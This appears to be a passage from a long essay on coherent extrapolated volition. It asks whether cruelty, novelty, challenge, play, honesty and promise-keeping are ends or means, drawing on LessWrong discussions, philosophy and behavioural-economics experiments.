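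An AI that describes what people want by listing features is likely to mistake attachment to a particular person for a preference for that person's features. It might notice that a man likes kind, funny women who play chess, and find him a woman who is kinder, funnier and better at chess than his wife. He would still want his wife, and learning more about the other woman's merits would not change that, because he never loved his wife as the best available example of a type.

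### People who enjoy cruelty

Some peculiar wishes, unlike the wish to count blades of grass, require other people to suffer. Suppose a man enjoys frightening his subordinates, knows exactly how they feel, and has no second-order desire to be different. If more information wouldn't change his mind, an individual extrapolation might have to include his cruelty as an end.

In his post, Habryka asks whether ruthless rulers are like this. He imagines Vladimir Putin with everything he wants, no threats to his power, and the ability to learn any fact and make himself wiser. Habryka guesses that Putin would then want a world of flourishing people, and that this world would be far better than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. He suspects that even humans might diverge widely as they grow wiser, and he doesn't claim that all minds would come to agree.

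Much of Habryka's argument is about the difference between a ruler's ends and his means of staying in power. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy off cronies and crush rivals to survive, whatever he would like to do. If nobody could overthrow him, he would no longer need these methods. He might still love admiration, but his admirers wouldn't have to suffer. Habryka adds that people who reach the top are selected more for competence than for cruelty, and that nations tend to exaggerate how evil their enemies are.

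Habryka concedes that some rulers might want to hurt an enemy for its own sake, but he expects this wish to stay small. A ruler who hated a man called Bob could have him tortured forever, but probably wouldn't fill galaxies with copies of Bob to torture. If a ruler wanted crowds of admirers or opponents to defeat, Habryka thinks an AI would design minds so specialised for these roles that they probably couldn't suffer. He compares them to the ideal source of beef, which would be muscle and fat growing without a cow.

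Several readers denied that cruelty is mostly a means. One thought that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others, and that this pleasure differs from the pleasure of being admired. The same reader argued that religious zealots who want sinners to burn in hell only because they think God wants it should stop wanting it if they learn that God doesn't exist. But hell may have become part of how they picture a just world, in which case they would still want it. Another reader expected that many people who practise ruthlessness as a means would come to value it for itself, as Allport's banker did with the sea. Habryka replied that reflection tends to undo such changes, because people get bored and imagine how else they might have turned out.

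Another suggestion was that a sadist's real end is the feeling of power, which an AI could give him without a victim. Habryka objected that the same reasoning would turn every wish into a wish for a feeling. In a test based on the working definition, the AI could offer the sadist the same thrill from a lifelike machine and tell him truthfully that the machine feels nothing. If he accepted, his victims were only a means. If he said that it doesn't count unless somebody is really afraid, their fear is an end for him.

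The most worrying reply was that cruelty could become more refined instead of fading. People who love it might explore it as others explore art, inventing new kinds of cruelty and even new kinds of goodness to destroy. Another reader complained that Habryka applied his argument to only one side, expecting a ruler to care about the full depth of other people's happiness but not of their submission. Habryka agreed that an active love of torture would be a much harder case, but he thought it was extremely rare and put the chance that Putin has it at about 3 per cent.

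The point about refinement seems right for anyone who has cruelty as an end. "Thought faster" helps people find better ways to get what they want, even if they want others to suffer. How much this matters depends on how common such people are, and the participants had only guesses. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* suggests that between 5 and 50 per cent of people value the suffering of others for its own sake. One of its readers guessed that about 1 per cent have more sadism than empathy, and that the risk of getting such a person as an all-powerful ruler might be about 10 per cent, because they seek power more than others do.

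One commenter on Habryka's post thought that the question had no answer yet, because CEV has no mathematical definition and the existing sketches amount to simulating someone for a long time, during which he might go mad. The commenter added that the same ruler could produce a good world or a hell, depending on whether the procedure healed his grudges. Habryka answered that the idea is clear enough for this kind of discussion, and that a faulty procedure would be no reason to expect a worse result from Putin in particular. This is a fair reply when comparing Putin with other people, but Habryka also compares Putin's extrapolated wishes with an empty universe, and a faulty procedure could change the outcome of that comparison.

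The ruler in this dispute decides the future alone, whereas CEV would combine his wishes with everybody else's. His victims' objections should then normally outweigh his pleasure, but this depends on the rule for combining wishes. In a 2023 note on Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in a rule proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under this rule, delegates bargain on people's behalf and judge each offer against what would happen if a randomly chosen person became dictator.

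Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, while each of the other 99 per cent would create a heaven if made dictator. If the 99 per cent value heaven at 1, nothing at all at 0 and hell at −100, a dictator chosen at random is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore do better to give the 1 per cent the entire future in return for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator.

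## Are novelty, challenge and play ends or means?

Those 99 per cent would have to live in whatever heaven they created, perhaps for millions of years. George Orwell and other critics complained that writers never manage to describe a utopia where anyone would want to live. Yudkowsky took up this problem in a series of posts on "fun theory" in 2008 and 2009. According to LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, its questions include how much fun there is in the universe and whether we will ever run out of it.

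Whether novelty, challenge and play are ends or means matters for extrapolation because a powerful AI would make many means unnecessary. Suppose Fred does crosswords only to keep his mind sharp, and travels only to find a better place to live. He would have no reason to do either if the AI could protect his mind and already knew where he would be happiest. If everything he did for fun were like this, he would soon have no reason to do any of it.

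In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people who play computer games must want something besides winning. If they played only to collect points, it would be simpler to make a game easier than to have one programmer make it hard and another write software that helps players past the hard parts. It would be simplest to sell a screen that says "YOU WIN", but hardly anyone would want that. One reader of the post, who was wealthy and fit enough to do almost anything else for fun, had spent just over 1,000 hours in three years on *World of Warcraft*.

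### Boredom as a value

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness as one of three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. He means that people want a steady supply of new things to learn, and that repetition without learning is supposed to bore them. Changing the colours in a level of *Super Mario Brothers* doesn't make it a new level, because the player has nothing new to work out.

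Some repetition is harmless. Nobody needs novelty in breathing, which we have to repeat to do anything else. We also shouldn't get bored with general activities such as learning from evidence or caring about other people, since these can take endlessly different forms. Yudkowsky thinks we should look for novelty in activities between these two extremes. He imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it can watch its own code run and sees the same few routines repeat on every move. A mind that could edit itself might sensibly exempt such routines from boredom, as ours exempts breathing.

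Evolution may have given us boredom because it makes us explore. Yudkowsky thinks we now want novelty for its own sake, just as we want sweets whether or not they help us reproduce. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he describes a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, and so replays its best experience forever. An AI that classified Fred's wish for novelty as a means could likewise give him the same experience over and over.

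Robin Hanson, commenting on the post about boredom, suspected that it described Yudkowsky's idea of boredom and not most people's. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep succeeding the same way year after year, and that when they want a new car, they want it for status. Another reader contrasted people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who need the latest *Final Fantasy*. An individual extrapolation can allow for these differences by giving each person as much novelty as they want. Hanson's point about status is a bigger problem for the view that novelty is an end, because it would make the new car a means. An AI could test this by asking whether the owner would still want a different car if nobody else ever saw it.

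A third reader described boredom as a signal from the parts of the mind whose goals are being neglected. If so, a person whose goals were all being met would not need it.

### When exploring is a means

Any agent with incomplete knowledge has to choose between using the best option it knows and trying others that might be better. Suppose Joan can play two slot machines. One pays a coin on 60 per cent of plays. The other has an unknown rate, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a single try will reveal it. She has N plays and wants only coins.

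If she stays with the familiar machine, she can expect 0.6N coins. If she tries the other one first, she can expect 0.5 from that play. There is a 60 per cent chance that its rate turns out to be below 0.6, in which case she goes back to the familiar machine. There is a 40 per cent chance that its rate is higher, and then it will average 0.8. Each remaining play is therefore worth

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68

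Her total is 0.5 + 0.68(N − 1), which is 0.08N − 0.18 more than she would get by staying. With two plays, trying the new machine loses her 0.02 of a coin on average. With three plays it gains her 0.06, and with a hundred, 7.82.

Once Joan knows the new machine's rate, she has nothing more to learn by trying it again. With a thousand plays, she would try it once and then repeat the better choice 999 times. Yudkowsky expects an AI whose only goal was making paperclips to behave like this on a larger scale, doing most of its research early and then using the best method over and over. He also wonders whether older people tolerate repetition better because they have less time left to use what they discover. Joan has the same reason not to try the new machine with only two plays left.

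Suppose the second machine turns out to pay 40 per cent of the time. Every further play on it costs Joan 0.2 of a coin on average, yet she goes back to it on every tenth turn. She may want variety for its own sake and think it worth the lost coins. Or she may switch out of habit, because switching has often worked well elsewhere.

An AI can't tell from her plays alone whether she has a taste for variety or a habit, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. She would make the same plays if she planned well and valued variety at more than 0.2 as she would if she had no such taste but a habit sometimes overrode her plans. Making the second machine worse doesn't settle the matter, because either a taste or a habit might give way if it were weak and persist if it were strong. Moving her to a room with new machines would help only if her habit depended on the old ones.

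A third possibility is that she suspects the machines' rates change over time, in which case she is still exploring, and variety is still a means. The AI could tell her that the rates are fixed and check that she believes it. It could then show her a record of her plays and ask what she thinks of them. If she had switched out of habit, she might be surprised and wish she had those coins back. If she wanted the variety, she would probably say the coins were well spent. But the AI would then be relying on her opinion of her choices as well as on the choices themselves.

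### Electric shocks

Psychologists have found that people will put up with a surprising amount to have something to do. In *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) asked students to sit alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, without phones or pens, and entertain themselves with their thoughts. About half rated their enjoyment at or below the midpoint of the scale. In a version done at home, people who only thought rated the experience 3.2 on average on a nine-point scale, while those who could read, listen to music or browse the web rated it 6.9.

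In another version, participants first felt an electric shock and said how much they would pay to avoid or repeat it. They then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that would give them the shock again. Among those who had said they would pay to avoid it, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women shocked themselves at least once. One man, whom the researchers left out of the averages, shocked himself 190 times.

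Kieran Fox and colleagues object in *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014) that 57 per cent of these participants never pressed the button and only 17 per cent pressed it more than twice, so nearly everyone spent nearly all of the time just thinking. In *Would you fund this movie?* (2014), Wilson and colleagues reply that they too had expected people to enjoy their thoughts and were surprised by the results. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022) reports that between 63 and 89 per cent of participants shocked themselves in later experiments. Helping some people to think pleasant thoughts and others to think unpleasant ones made no clear difference to the number of shocks, so people probably don't shock themselves mainly to escape bad thoughts.

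The shock in Wilson and colleagues' experiment was almost certainly a means. If participants had been given a novel, few would have pressed the button just to feel the pain. It is harder to say what the shock was a means to, because some participants may have wanted something to happen, while others may have wanted only to stop feeling bored. An AI could satisfy the second group by making them comfortable with an empty room, but this would not give the first group what they wanted.

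### Monkeys that want early news

Curiosity is a wish for information, and information is usually valuable because it helps people act. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) tested whether monkeys want information even when they can't use it. On each trial, a monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it. One target produced a symbol that showed whether the coming drink of water would be large or small, while the other produced a symbol unrelated to the drink's size. The drink came a few seconds after the choice, and both sizes were equally likely whichever target the monkey had picked.

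Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative target about 80 per cent of the time and the other nearly always. The monkeys might have been using the information to get their mouths ready, so the researchers ran a second task in which the monkeys always learned the size well before the drink came, and could choose only whether to learn it at once or after a delay. Both preferred to learn it at once. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the other colour.

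Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded from 47 presumed dopamine neurons. Those that responded to the promise of a large drink also tended to respond to the promise of information. In the monkey whose choices varied, the neurons' responses to the two targets differed more on days when it chose information more often. The researchers conclude that monkeys treat information about rewards as if it were a reward.

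But they acknowledge that they don't know why the information is rewarding. Suppose a monkey is equally likely to get a large or a small drink. Learning that the drink will be large gives it 3 units of pleasure from looking forward to it, and learning that it will be small causes 1 unit of disappointment. Learning the size then brings an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1, compared with 0 for waiting without knowing. The monkey would always choose to learn the size, but it would do so for the pleasure of anticipation. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016) presents a model of this kind, in which surprisingly good news makes anticipation more enjoyable. The model reproduces the choices that monkeys made in a related experiment.

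An AI would treat curious people differently under the two explanations. Someone who values knowing as an end should see some value in knowing bad news too, even if dread sometimes outweighs it. Someone who only enjoys anticipation could be just as content with false good news, at least until the truth came out. The monkeys in these tasks were always waiting for water, so we can learn little from their choices about how they would have treated bad news.

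### Learning to like hard problems

Challenge usually involves effort, and many psychologists and economists assume that people dislike effort and avoid it when they can. In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022), Clay, Mlynski and colleagues tested whether people can learn to seek it. In the laboratory, 121 students watched a series of letters and pressed a key when a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. They won up to 60 cents after each round. One group's prize depended on how hard they were working, which the researchers judged mainly from the timing of their heartbeats, while the other group's prize was random.

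The students then chose how difficult their next arithmetic problems would be, from level 1 to level 5. They knew they would get no more money and wouldn't learn how well they had done. Those who had earned money for effort chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 for the others.

Five online experiments with 1,457 people used the difficulty of the memory task in place of heart measurements. Only two of the five showed a statistically significant difference on their own. Across all five combined, the group paid for harder tasks chose problems that were 0.22 of a standard deviation more difficult. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the rewarded group would pick harder problems than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 per cent of the time.

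The effect is small, but the training took only about 15 minutes. The effect also carried over to a different kind of task and lasted through all 50 problems, even though participants knew that effort would earn them nothing. We would expect this if effort had started to become an end for some of them, since value spreads to whatever regularly comes before a reward. But Clay and colleagues can't rule out that people had only formed a short-lived habit of choosing hard tasks. They also couldn't tell whether people enjoyed the effort or were only drawn to it. *The pleasure of effort* (2025) builds on their method and reports bodily signs of pleasure in response to mental challenges.

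They also suggest why people so often avoid effort outside the laboratory. Schools and employers mostly reward success, and people fail more often at hard tasks, so they may learn to associate effort with failure. If so, Fred's dislike of hard problems may come more from his schooling than from the problems themselves. The extrapolation should still start from that dislike, but should also account for whether he would want to lose it if he knew where it came from.

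### The experience machine

If people want novelty and challenge as ends, they may want the real thing or only the experience of it. Nozick's experience machine separates the two by providing the experience without the real thing. For the rest of his life, it could give Fred the experience of writing a great poem or loving someone who loves him back, and he would not remember plugging in. With its optional randomiser, he would never know what was coming next. It could also make him feel that he had struggled with a mathematical proof and finally solved it, although he had proved nothing.

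According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent of the people Dan Weijers surveyed for a 2014 paper said they would not plug in. This seems to show that most people want more than experiences. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Without them, more than three quarters of the remaining respondents still refused.

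De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, argued that people refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have, which economists call status quo bias. In his reversed version of the story, a stranger comes to your door and explains that your life so far has been a simulation, which you can leave or return to with no memory of the visit. De Brigard gave this scenario to 72 students in three groups of 24, with a different account of their real lives for each group.

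| What the students heard about their real life | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared about reality above all else, few would stay. De Brigard concludes that the usual reaction to Nozick's story isn't evidence that people value contact with reality. This goes a little too far. If a preference for the life they knew were the whole explanation, most of the students who heard nothing about their real lives would have stayed, but 54 per cent chose to leave. With only 24 people, though, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The prison result shows only that people would not accept any hardship for the sake of reality, which could still be one of their ends.

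Weijers tried to remove status quo bias altogether. He described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all of his best experiences in the machine, and asked people which life the stranger should choose. This time 55 per cent favoured the machine. Removing this bias therefore made a large difference, although people may also be more willing to choose pleasure for a stranger than for themselves.

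An AI should be careful about dismissing a preference for the status quo as mere bias. Fred may refuse to plug into the experience machine because he wants to keep his wife and his half-written history of bus shelters, not because he values reality in general. Cohen wanted to keep his old eraser for much the same reason. If the machine appeals to Fred because it would make him feel he had finished his book, the AI could ask whether he would accept that feeling if the book stayed unfinished.

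### Suits and the value of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer tries to get a ball into a hole, but she accepts rules that forbid easy methods, such as dropping it in by hand, because without the rules she would have no game to play.

A golfer almost reverses the usual relation between ends and means when she aims at the hole so that she can experience trying to reach it. Her plans end with the ball in the hole, so an AI that read them might put it there for her. But she wants to get it there by hitting it with a club. By the working definition, having the ball in the hole isn't an end for her, since she would reject that result if she could get it without playing. Yudkowsky's decision-maker can represent this preference if its outcomes are whole histories, so that it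 assigns a higher utility to "in the hole after four strokes" than to "in the hole because a machine put it there".

Suits imagines a utopia in which machines supply everything anyone could need, so nobody has to work. People have no psychological troubles left to cure, and scientists have nothing left to discover. He argues that only games would then be left to fill people's lives. Someone who loves carpentry could still build a house by hand, but he would be accepting an unnecessary obstacle, so his carpentry would be a game.

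But the Grasshopper, Suits's main character, foresees that some people in this utopia would decide that a life of games isn't worth living. They would persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones, and that solved problems need solving again. These people want to be useful, and a game can't give them that if they know nothing depends on it.

People who value being useful as an end want to meet needs that would otherwise go unmet, so an AI that met every need would take away something they value. But the AI couldn't restore it just by leaving somebody in need, because a doctor who wants to be useful presumably doesn't want people to fall ill so that she can treat them. If she did, she would care about her patients' recovery only as a chance to be useful. More probably, she would give up some of her usefulness for their health and still miss it, as people do when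 they give up an end.

### Purpose in *Deep Utopia*

Bostrom examines such a world at length in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he considers what would happen if machines made people's leisure activities unnecessary as well as their jobs. Many people spend their free time on activities that serve a further purpose, such as shopping, exercising or studying. If a drug could keep Joan fit and an AI could choose better clothes for her than she could, she would have no practical reason to go to the gym or the shops, though she could still go if she enjoyed it.

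Bostrom thinks that much could remain valuable even then, including pleasure, rich experience and activities that people do for their own sake. People could also give themselves artificial purposes. Joan might decide to climb a mountain without help, accepting that limit as Suits's players accept rules. Or she might use technology to give herself a strong desire to climb it, which would be real even though she had arranged to have it.

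Other purposes could survive because they depend on what people want from one another. If a daughter wants her father to read her a bedtime story, a machine with a better voice can't do it for him. Someone who wants to honour her grandparents by keeping up their traditions may not be able to hand the task to a robot. Bostrom finds more room for purpose here than in a world where everyone plays alone. Perhaps some of Suits's discontented utopians would be satisfied, because the father is useful to his daughter even though she lacks nothing else.

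This depends on whether the other person's wish is itself an end. If the daughter wants her father to read to her only because he does it well, a better reader could replace him, but not if she wants his company. So the AI has to work out which of her wishes are ends before it can tell whether the father would still have his purpose.

### Editing boredom away

A person who could alter her own mind might not need novelty, challenge or play. *Against Against Boredom*, a LessWrong post, quotes a proposal that people in an advanced future might edit boredom out of their lives. Bostrom also expects that technology could easily abolish the feeling of boredom, but he distinguishes that feeling from actual monotony. If Joan never got bored, the AI could repeat her best evening forever without her ever complaining.

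*Against Against Boredom* opposes editing out boredom, arguing that this would improve people's feelings at the expense of their well-being. It starts from an agent that tries to keep many future states within its reach, which a mind content with repetition would have no reason to do. It also appeals to Chesterton's fence, the principle that we shouldn't take down a fence before we know why somebody built it. A gentler suggestion in the discussion is to leave boredom alone and fill the world with interesting things, just as we can prevent pain by preventing injuries instead of removing people's ability to feel it.

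For an individual extrapolation, the simplest reply is that Joan would have to want the edit. Suppose she now values a varied life at 10 and an endlessly repeated evening at 2, even if it would never bore her. After the edit, she might value the repeated evening at 10. But the AI has to judge the edit by what she wants before it, and by that standard the value of her life would fall from 10 to 2, so she should refuse.

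Suppose instead that she wants variety only because boredom is unpleasant. She would value the repeated evening at 2 if it bored her, but at 11 if it didn't, since it is the best evening she has ever had. The edit would raise the value of her evenings from 10 to 11, so she should accept it. The reply therefore works only for people who want novelty as an end.

Many people would probably want something in between. Joan might ask to be free of boredom on long flights, or while practising scales so that she could play harder pieces, and still want to get tired of repeating the same evening. Yudkowsky allows for this by letting a mind exempt some of its routines from boredom. Others might want to be rid of boredom entirely. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to become "orgasmium", a being that does nothing but feel pleasure, once people had met their obligations to prevent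 suffering elsewhere. If that reader would still want this after learning more and thinking longer, the AI would have no ground under Yudkowsky's definition for leaving it out of their volition.

More reflection might lead Joan to the same conclusion, and her extrapolated volition would then include it. But the AI would have to let her reach that conclusion while she could still get bored.

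## Are honesty, fairness and promise-keeping ends or means?

Honesty, fairness and promise-keeping govern how people treat one another. They usually benefit the people who practice them, because others prefer to deal with someone they can trust. If people valued these habits only for that benefit, someone who no longer needed anyone's cooperation would have no use for them.

### How cooperation pays

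Economists often study cooperation with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about these payoffs should defect, since defecting gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3.

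Repeating the game can change this. Suppose Omar and Ruth trade with each other, and after each round there is a probability w that they will meet again. Both intend to cooperate until the other defects, and then to defect forever. If Omar keeps cooperating, he gets 3 in every round that takes place, so he can expect a total of

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

If he defects now, he gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

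5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least one half. If w is 0.9, Omar can expect 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting. If w is 0.2, he can expect 3.75 from cooperating and 5.25 from defecting. He gains nothing by planning to defect later, because he faces the same choice in every round.

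The threat of retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile but doesn't guarantee it. If Omar and Ruth each expect the other to cheat, both do best by cheating, no matter how often they meet. On these assumptions, Omar cooperates only as a means, so he would cheat Ruth if he knew that today's trade was their last.

### When nobody can retaliate

Now suppose an AI gives Omar everything he used to get by trading, and protects him from anyone he might cheat. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't cover what people would want if they were more powerful, but an AI that served them might make them more powerful. Readers of Habryka's post disagreed about what a ruler in that position would want. The working definition raises almost the same question about Omar: would he still want to be honest if he could get the benefits of honesty in some other way?

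In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that anyone with such a ring would behave like this, because people are just only when they can't get away with injustice.

David Hume took a less cynical view. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argued that rules of justice would be useless if nature gave everyone all they could want. He also argued that if we lived among creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, we would not owe them justice, but humanity would require us to treat them gently. On this view, a very powerful Omar could stop caring about fair shares and still be kind. Some rules of fairness probably would lapse in this way. People ration water during a drought, for example, but they don't ration seawater because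 there is plenty for everyone.

These habits may also have begun as means and become ends, like the banker's love of the sea. Suppose Omar promised a dying friend that he would scatter her ashes on a certain hill. Nobody else knows about the promise, and the hill is a long way off. If he would go even when he needed nothing from anyone, he isn't going to protect his reputation. He might be going because he promised, or because he cares about what she wanted. To find out which, the AI could compare this with a case in which she mentioned the same wish but he promised nothing. If he would go only when he had promised, keeping his word is an end for him.

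### Dispositions that pay

The philosopher David Gauthier gave a third answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that it can be rational to be a trustworthy person even in one-time dealings, because others can partly tell whether someone is trustworthy.

We can illustrate this with the payoffs above. Suppose Omar wants to make a single deal with a stranger who keeps her word, but who will cooperate only if she thinks he will too. Otherwise she refuses, and each of them gets 1. She judges people correctly with probability p. If Omar is trustworthy, he gets 3 when she judges him correctly and 1 when she doesn't, which averages 1 + 2p. If he is a cheat, he gets 5 when she misjudges him and 1 when she doesn't, which averages 5 − 4p. Being trustworthy is better if p is more than two thirds. At 0.8, it brings him 2.6 on average, while being a cheat brings him 1.8. (Gauthier's own version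 also allows for honest people who misjudge a cheat and lose by it.)

But once the stranger has done her part, Omar could get 5 by cheating and only 3 by keeping his word. Gauthier held that it is rational to act on any disposition that is rational to have. Parfit disagreed. In *Reasons and Persons*, he describes a man who takes a drug that makes him irrational, so that a robber's threats no longer work on him. What the man does under the drug's influence is irrational, even though it was rational to take it.

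An extrapolation can leave this dispute open, because Gauthier's argument applies only while Omar needs other people to cooperate with him. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit doesn't cover animals or others who have nothing to offer. If an AI supplied all of Omar's needs, other people would have nothing to offer him. If he had become trustworthy only as a policy for getting good deals, he would then have no reason to stay trustworthy.

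The economist Robert Frank reached a different result by asking what makes people trustworthy. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), he argued that emotions commit us to acts against our material interest. Suppose a man would lose $300 in earnings by spending a day in court to recover a stolen $200 briefcase. A thief who knows that the man thinks only about money can steal it safely, but a thief who expects him to be furious will leave it alone. Similarly, someone who would feel guilty about cheating makes a good business partner, provided that others can recognise this in him. Frank and two psychologists found that people who had talked for half an hour could predict better than chance which of them would defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

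These benefits go to people who really mind cheating. By the working definition, honesty is at least partly an end for them, even if guilt evolved because it helped our ancestors find partners. An AI could tell the two kinds of Omar apart by offering, after his last deal, to remove his reluctance to cheat. He would have no objection if his honesty was a policy, but he would probably be appalled if he cares about honesty itself. Even then, he might be happy to lose his anger about the briefcase.

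### What people do when it can't pay

Researchers can put volunteers in situations where cooperation brings no reward, though they can't give them absolute power. In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who can't respond. Christoph Engel reviewed more than a hundred such experiments in 2011 and found that people gave away 28 per cent on average, though more than a third gave nothing.

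This looks like good evidence that sharing is an end for many people, but some of them may share only to avoid seeming mean. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) gave people $10 to divide with a stranger, then offered them $9 to leave without the stranger learning there had been money to divide. About a third took the $9. They could have kept all $10, or kept the same $9 and given the stranger $1, so neither wanting only money nor wanting the stranger to have some explains their choice. In a version where the stranger would never have learned where a gift came from, almost nobody took the $9.

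There is better evidence that people value keeping promises. Christoph Vanberg (2008) had pairs of people exchange messages before one person in each pair decided whether to be generous to the other. He then gave some of the deciders a new partner, who had received a promise from somebody else and didn't know about the switch. The new partners expected as much as the old ones would have, but deciders were more likely to be generous when they had made the promise themselves. They apparently cared about keeping their own word as well as not disappointing people.

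People also seem to stay honest under some temptation. In a 2019 study, Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at reception desks in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owners of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with about $13. The staff may have wanted to spare the owner a bigger loss, or to avoid feeling like thieves. It is hard to see why a little cash would make them more honest if they thought of honesty only as a way to avoid trouble.

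How people behave in such experiments depends greatly on where they live. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2005) ran experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In one game, one player proposed how to divide some money, and neither got anything if the other refused. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half. People tended to offer more in societies where they often bought and sold in markets, or where they gained a lot by working with people outside the family. Some of the highest offers came from the Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews and share the catch by detailed rules, and some of the lowest came from the Machiguenga of Peru, who rarely work with anyone outside their families.

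In this game, a proposer may make a generous offer only because they fear a refusal. But people also seemed to apply rules from everyday life. When the Orma of Kenya played a game about paying into a common fund, they named it after the collections their villages hold for schools and roads. If people in Boston or London also apply everyday rules, they may share with a stranger in a laboratory because sharing usually benefits them elsewhere.

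### Does thinking make people selfish?

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak developed this idea in 2012. They argued that people who benefit from cooperating in daily life will cooperate without thinking, but that if they stop to think about an anonymous, one-time game, they will realise that selfishness pays better. If they are right, an AI that used CEV to extrapolate what people would want if they "thought faster" might conclude that they would want to be less generous.

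In one of their experiments, groups of four students each received $4 and chose how much to put into a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and divided it equally, so each dollar a student put in returned only 50 cents to that student. If all four gave everything, each would have $8, but a student who kept their $4 while the others gave everything would have $10. Some students had to decide within 10 seconds, while others had to wait at least that long. Among those who kept to the time limits, the hurried students gave 15.3 percentage points more.

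Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories. On average, people told to hurry gave 0.37 percentage points less than those told to wait, practically no difference. But 66 per cent of the hurried group took too long. When the researchers left out everyone who broke the time limits, as the original study had, the hurried group gave 10.4 points more.

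That gap doesn't show that hurrying makes people more generous. Leaving out the slow people removed most of the hurried group but few of those who had to wait, so the hurried group was left with a larger share of quick deciders, who tend to give more even when nobody hurries them. But because two thirds of the hurried group missed the deadline, the experiment also isn't a strong test of how hurrying affects giving.

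Other studies disagree. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports an experiment with fewer missed deadlines, in which hurried people cooperated more. It also notes that in an earlier review by Rand, none of the 12 time-limit studies by unconnected researchers had found this. In *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues combined 82 experiments with 29,087 participants. They found a small effect of intuition on cooperation, but it depended entirely on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. So there is little reason to expect a few more seconds of thought to make people selfish. Experiments of this kind can't show whether a thousand years of thought would.

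### Learning to cooperate in twenty minutes

In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand tried to produce both generosity and its absence in the laboratory. They had 96 people play about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. For one group, each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another with the same partner. For the other, the chance was only 1/8, and the reward for cheating a cooperator was higher.

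People mostly cooperated in the long games and mostly defected in the short ones, as expected from the earlier calculation. In the long games, someone who defected against a cooperative partner gained 1 at once but could expect to lose 3 in each of seven later rounds, or 21 in all. In the short games, a defector gained 2 and could expect to lose only about 0.43, because another round was unlikely.

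Everyone then played several anonymous games, each only once. In the dictator game, people who had played the long games gave away 22.7 per cent of their money, compared with 9.5 per cent for the others. The researchers had given the long-game players less to start with, so higher earnings don't explain the difference. In an online version with 237 Americans, the averages were 27.4 and 16.5 per cent, even though the recipients had taken no part in the earlier games, so the players weren't repaying earlier partners.

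One explanation is that cooperating had benefited people dozens of times in the long games, so they kept doing it out of habit, without considering that it no longer did. The results support this, because the difference between the groups was mainly among the 65 people who got at least one of three trick questions wrong. (For example, if 10 printers take 10 seconds to print 10 pages, how long do 50 printers take to print 50? The answer is 10 seconds, but 50 comes to mind first.) Among the 31 who got all three right, there was no clear difference, though with so few people the researchers could have missed one.

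The other explanation is that people had begun to value cooperation. Peysakhovich and Rand favour something like this because of a second experiment, with 122 people, in which those who had played the long games spent more of their own money punishing people who had treated somebody else selfishly. The players hadn't practised punishing anyone, and earlier research had found that people who cooperate more don't generally punish more. Peysakhovich and Rand concluded that participants had absorbed a norm, a view of how people ought to behave. This is a reasonable argument against explaining the result as a simple habit of choosing "cooperate". But people who absorb a norm in 20 minutes might lose it just as fast, and in related experiments by other researchers, cooperation collapsed soon after the rules stopped supporting it.

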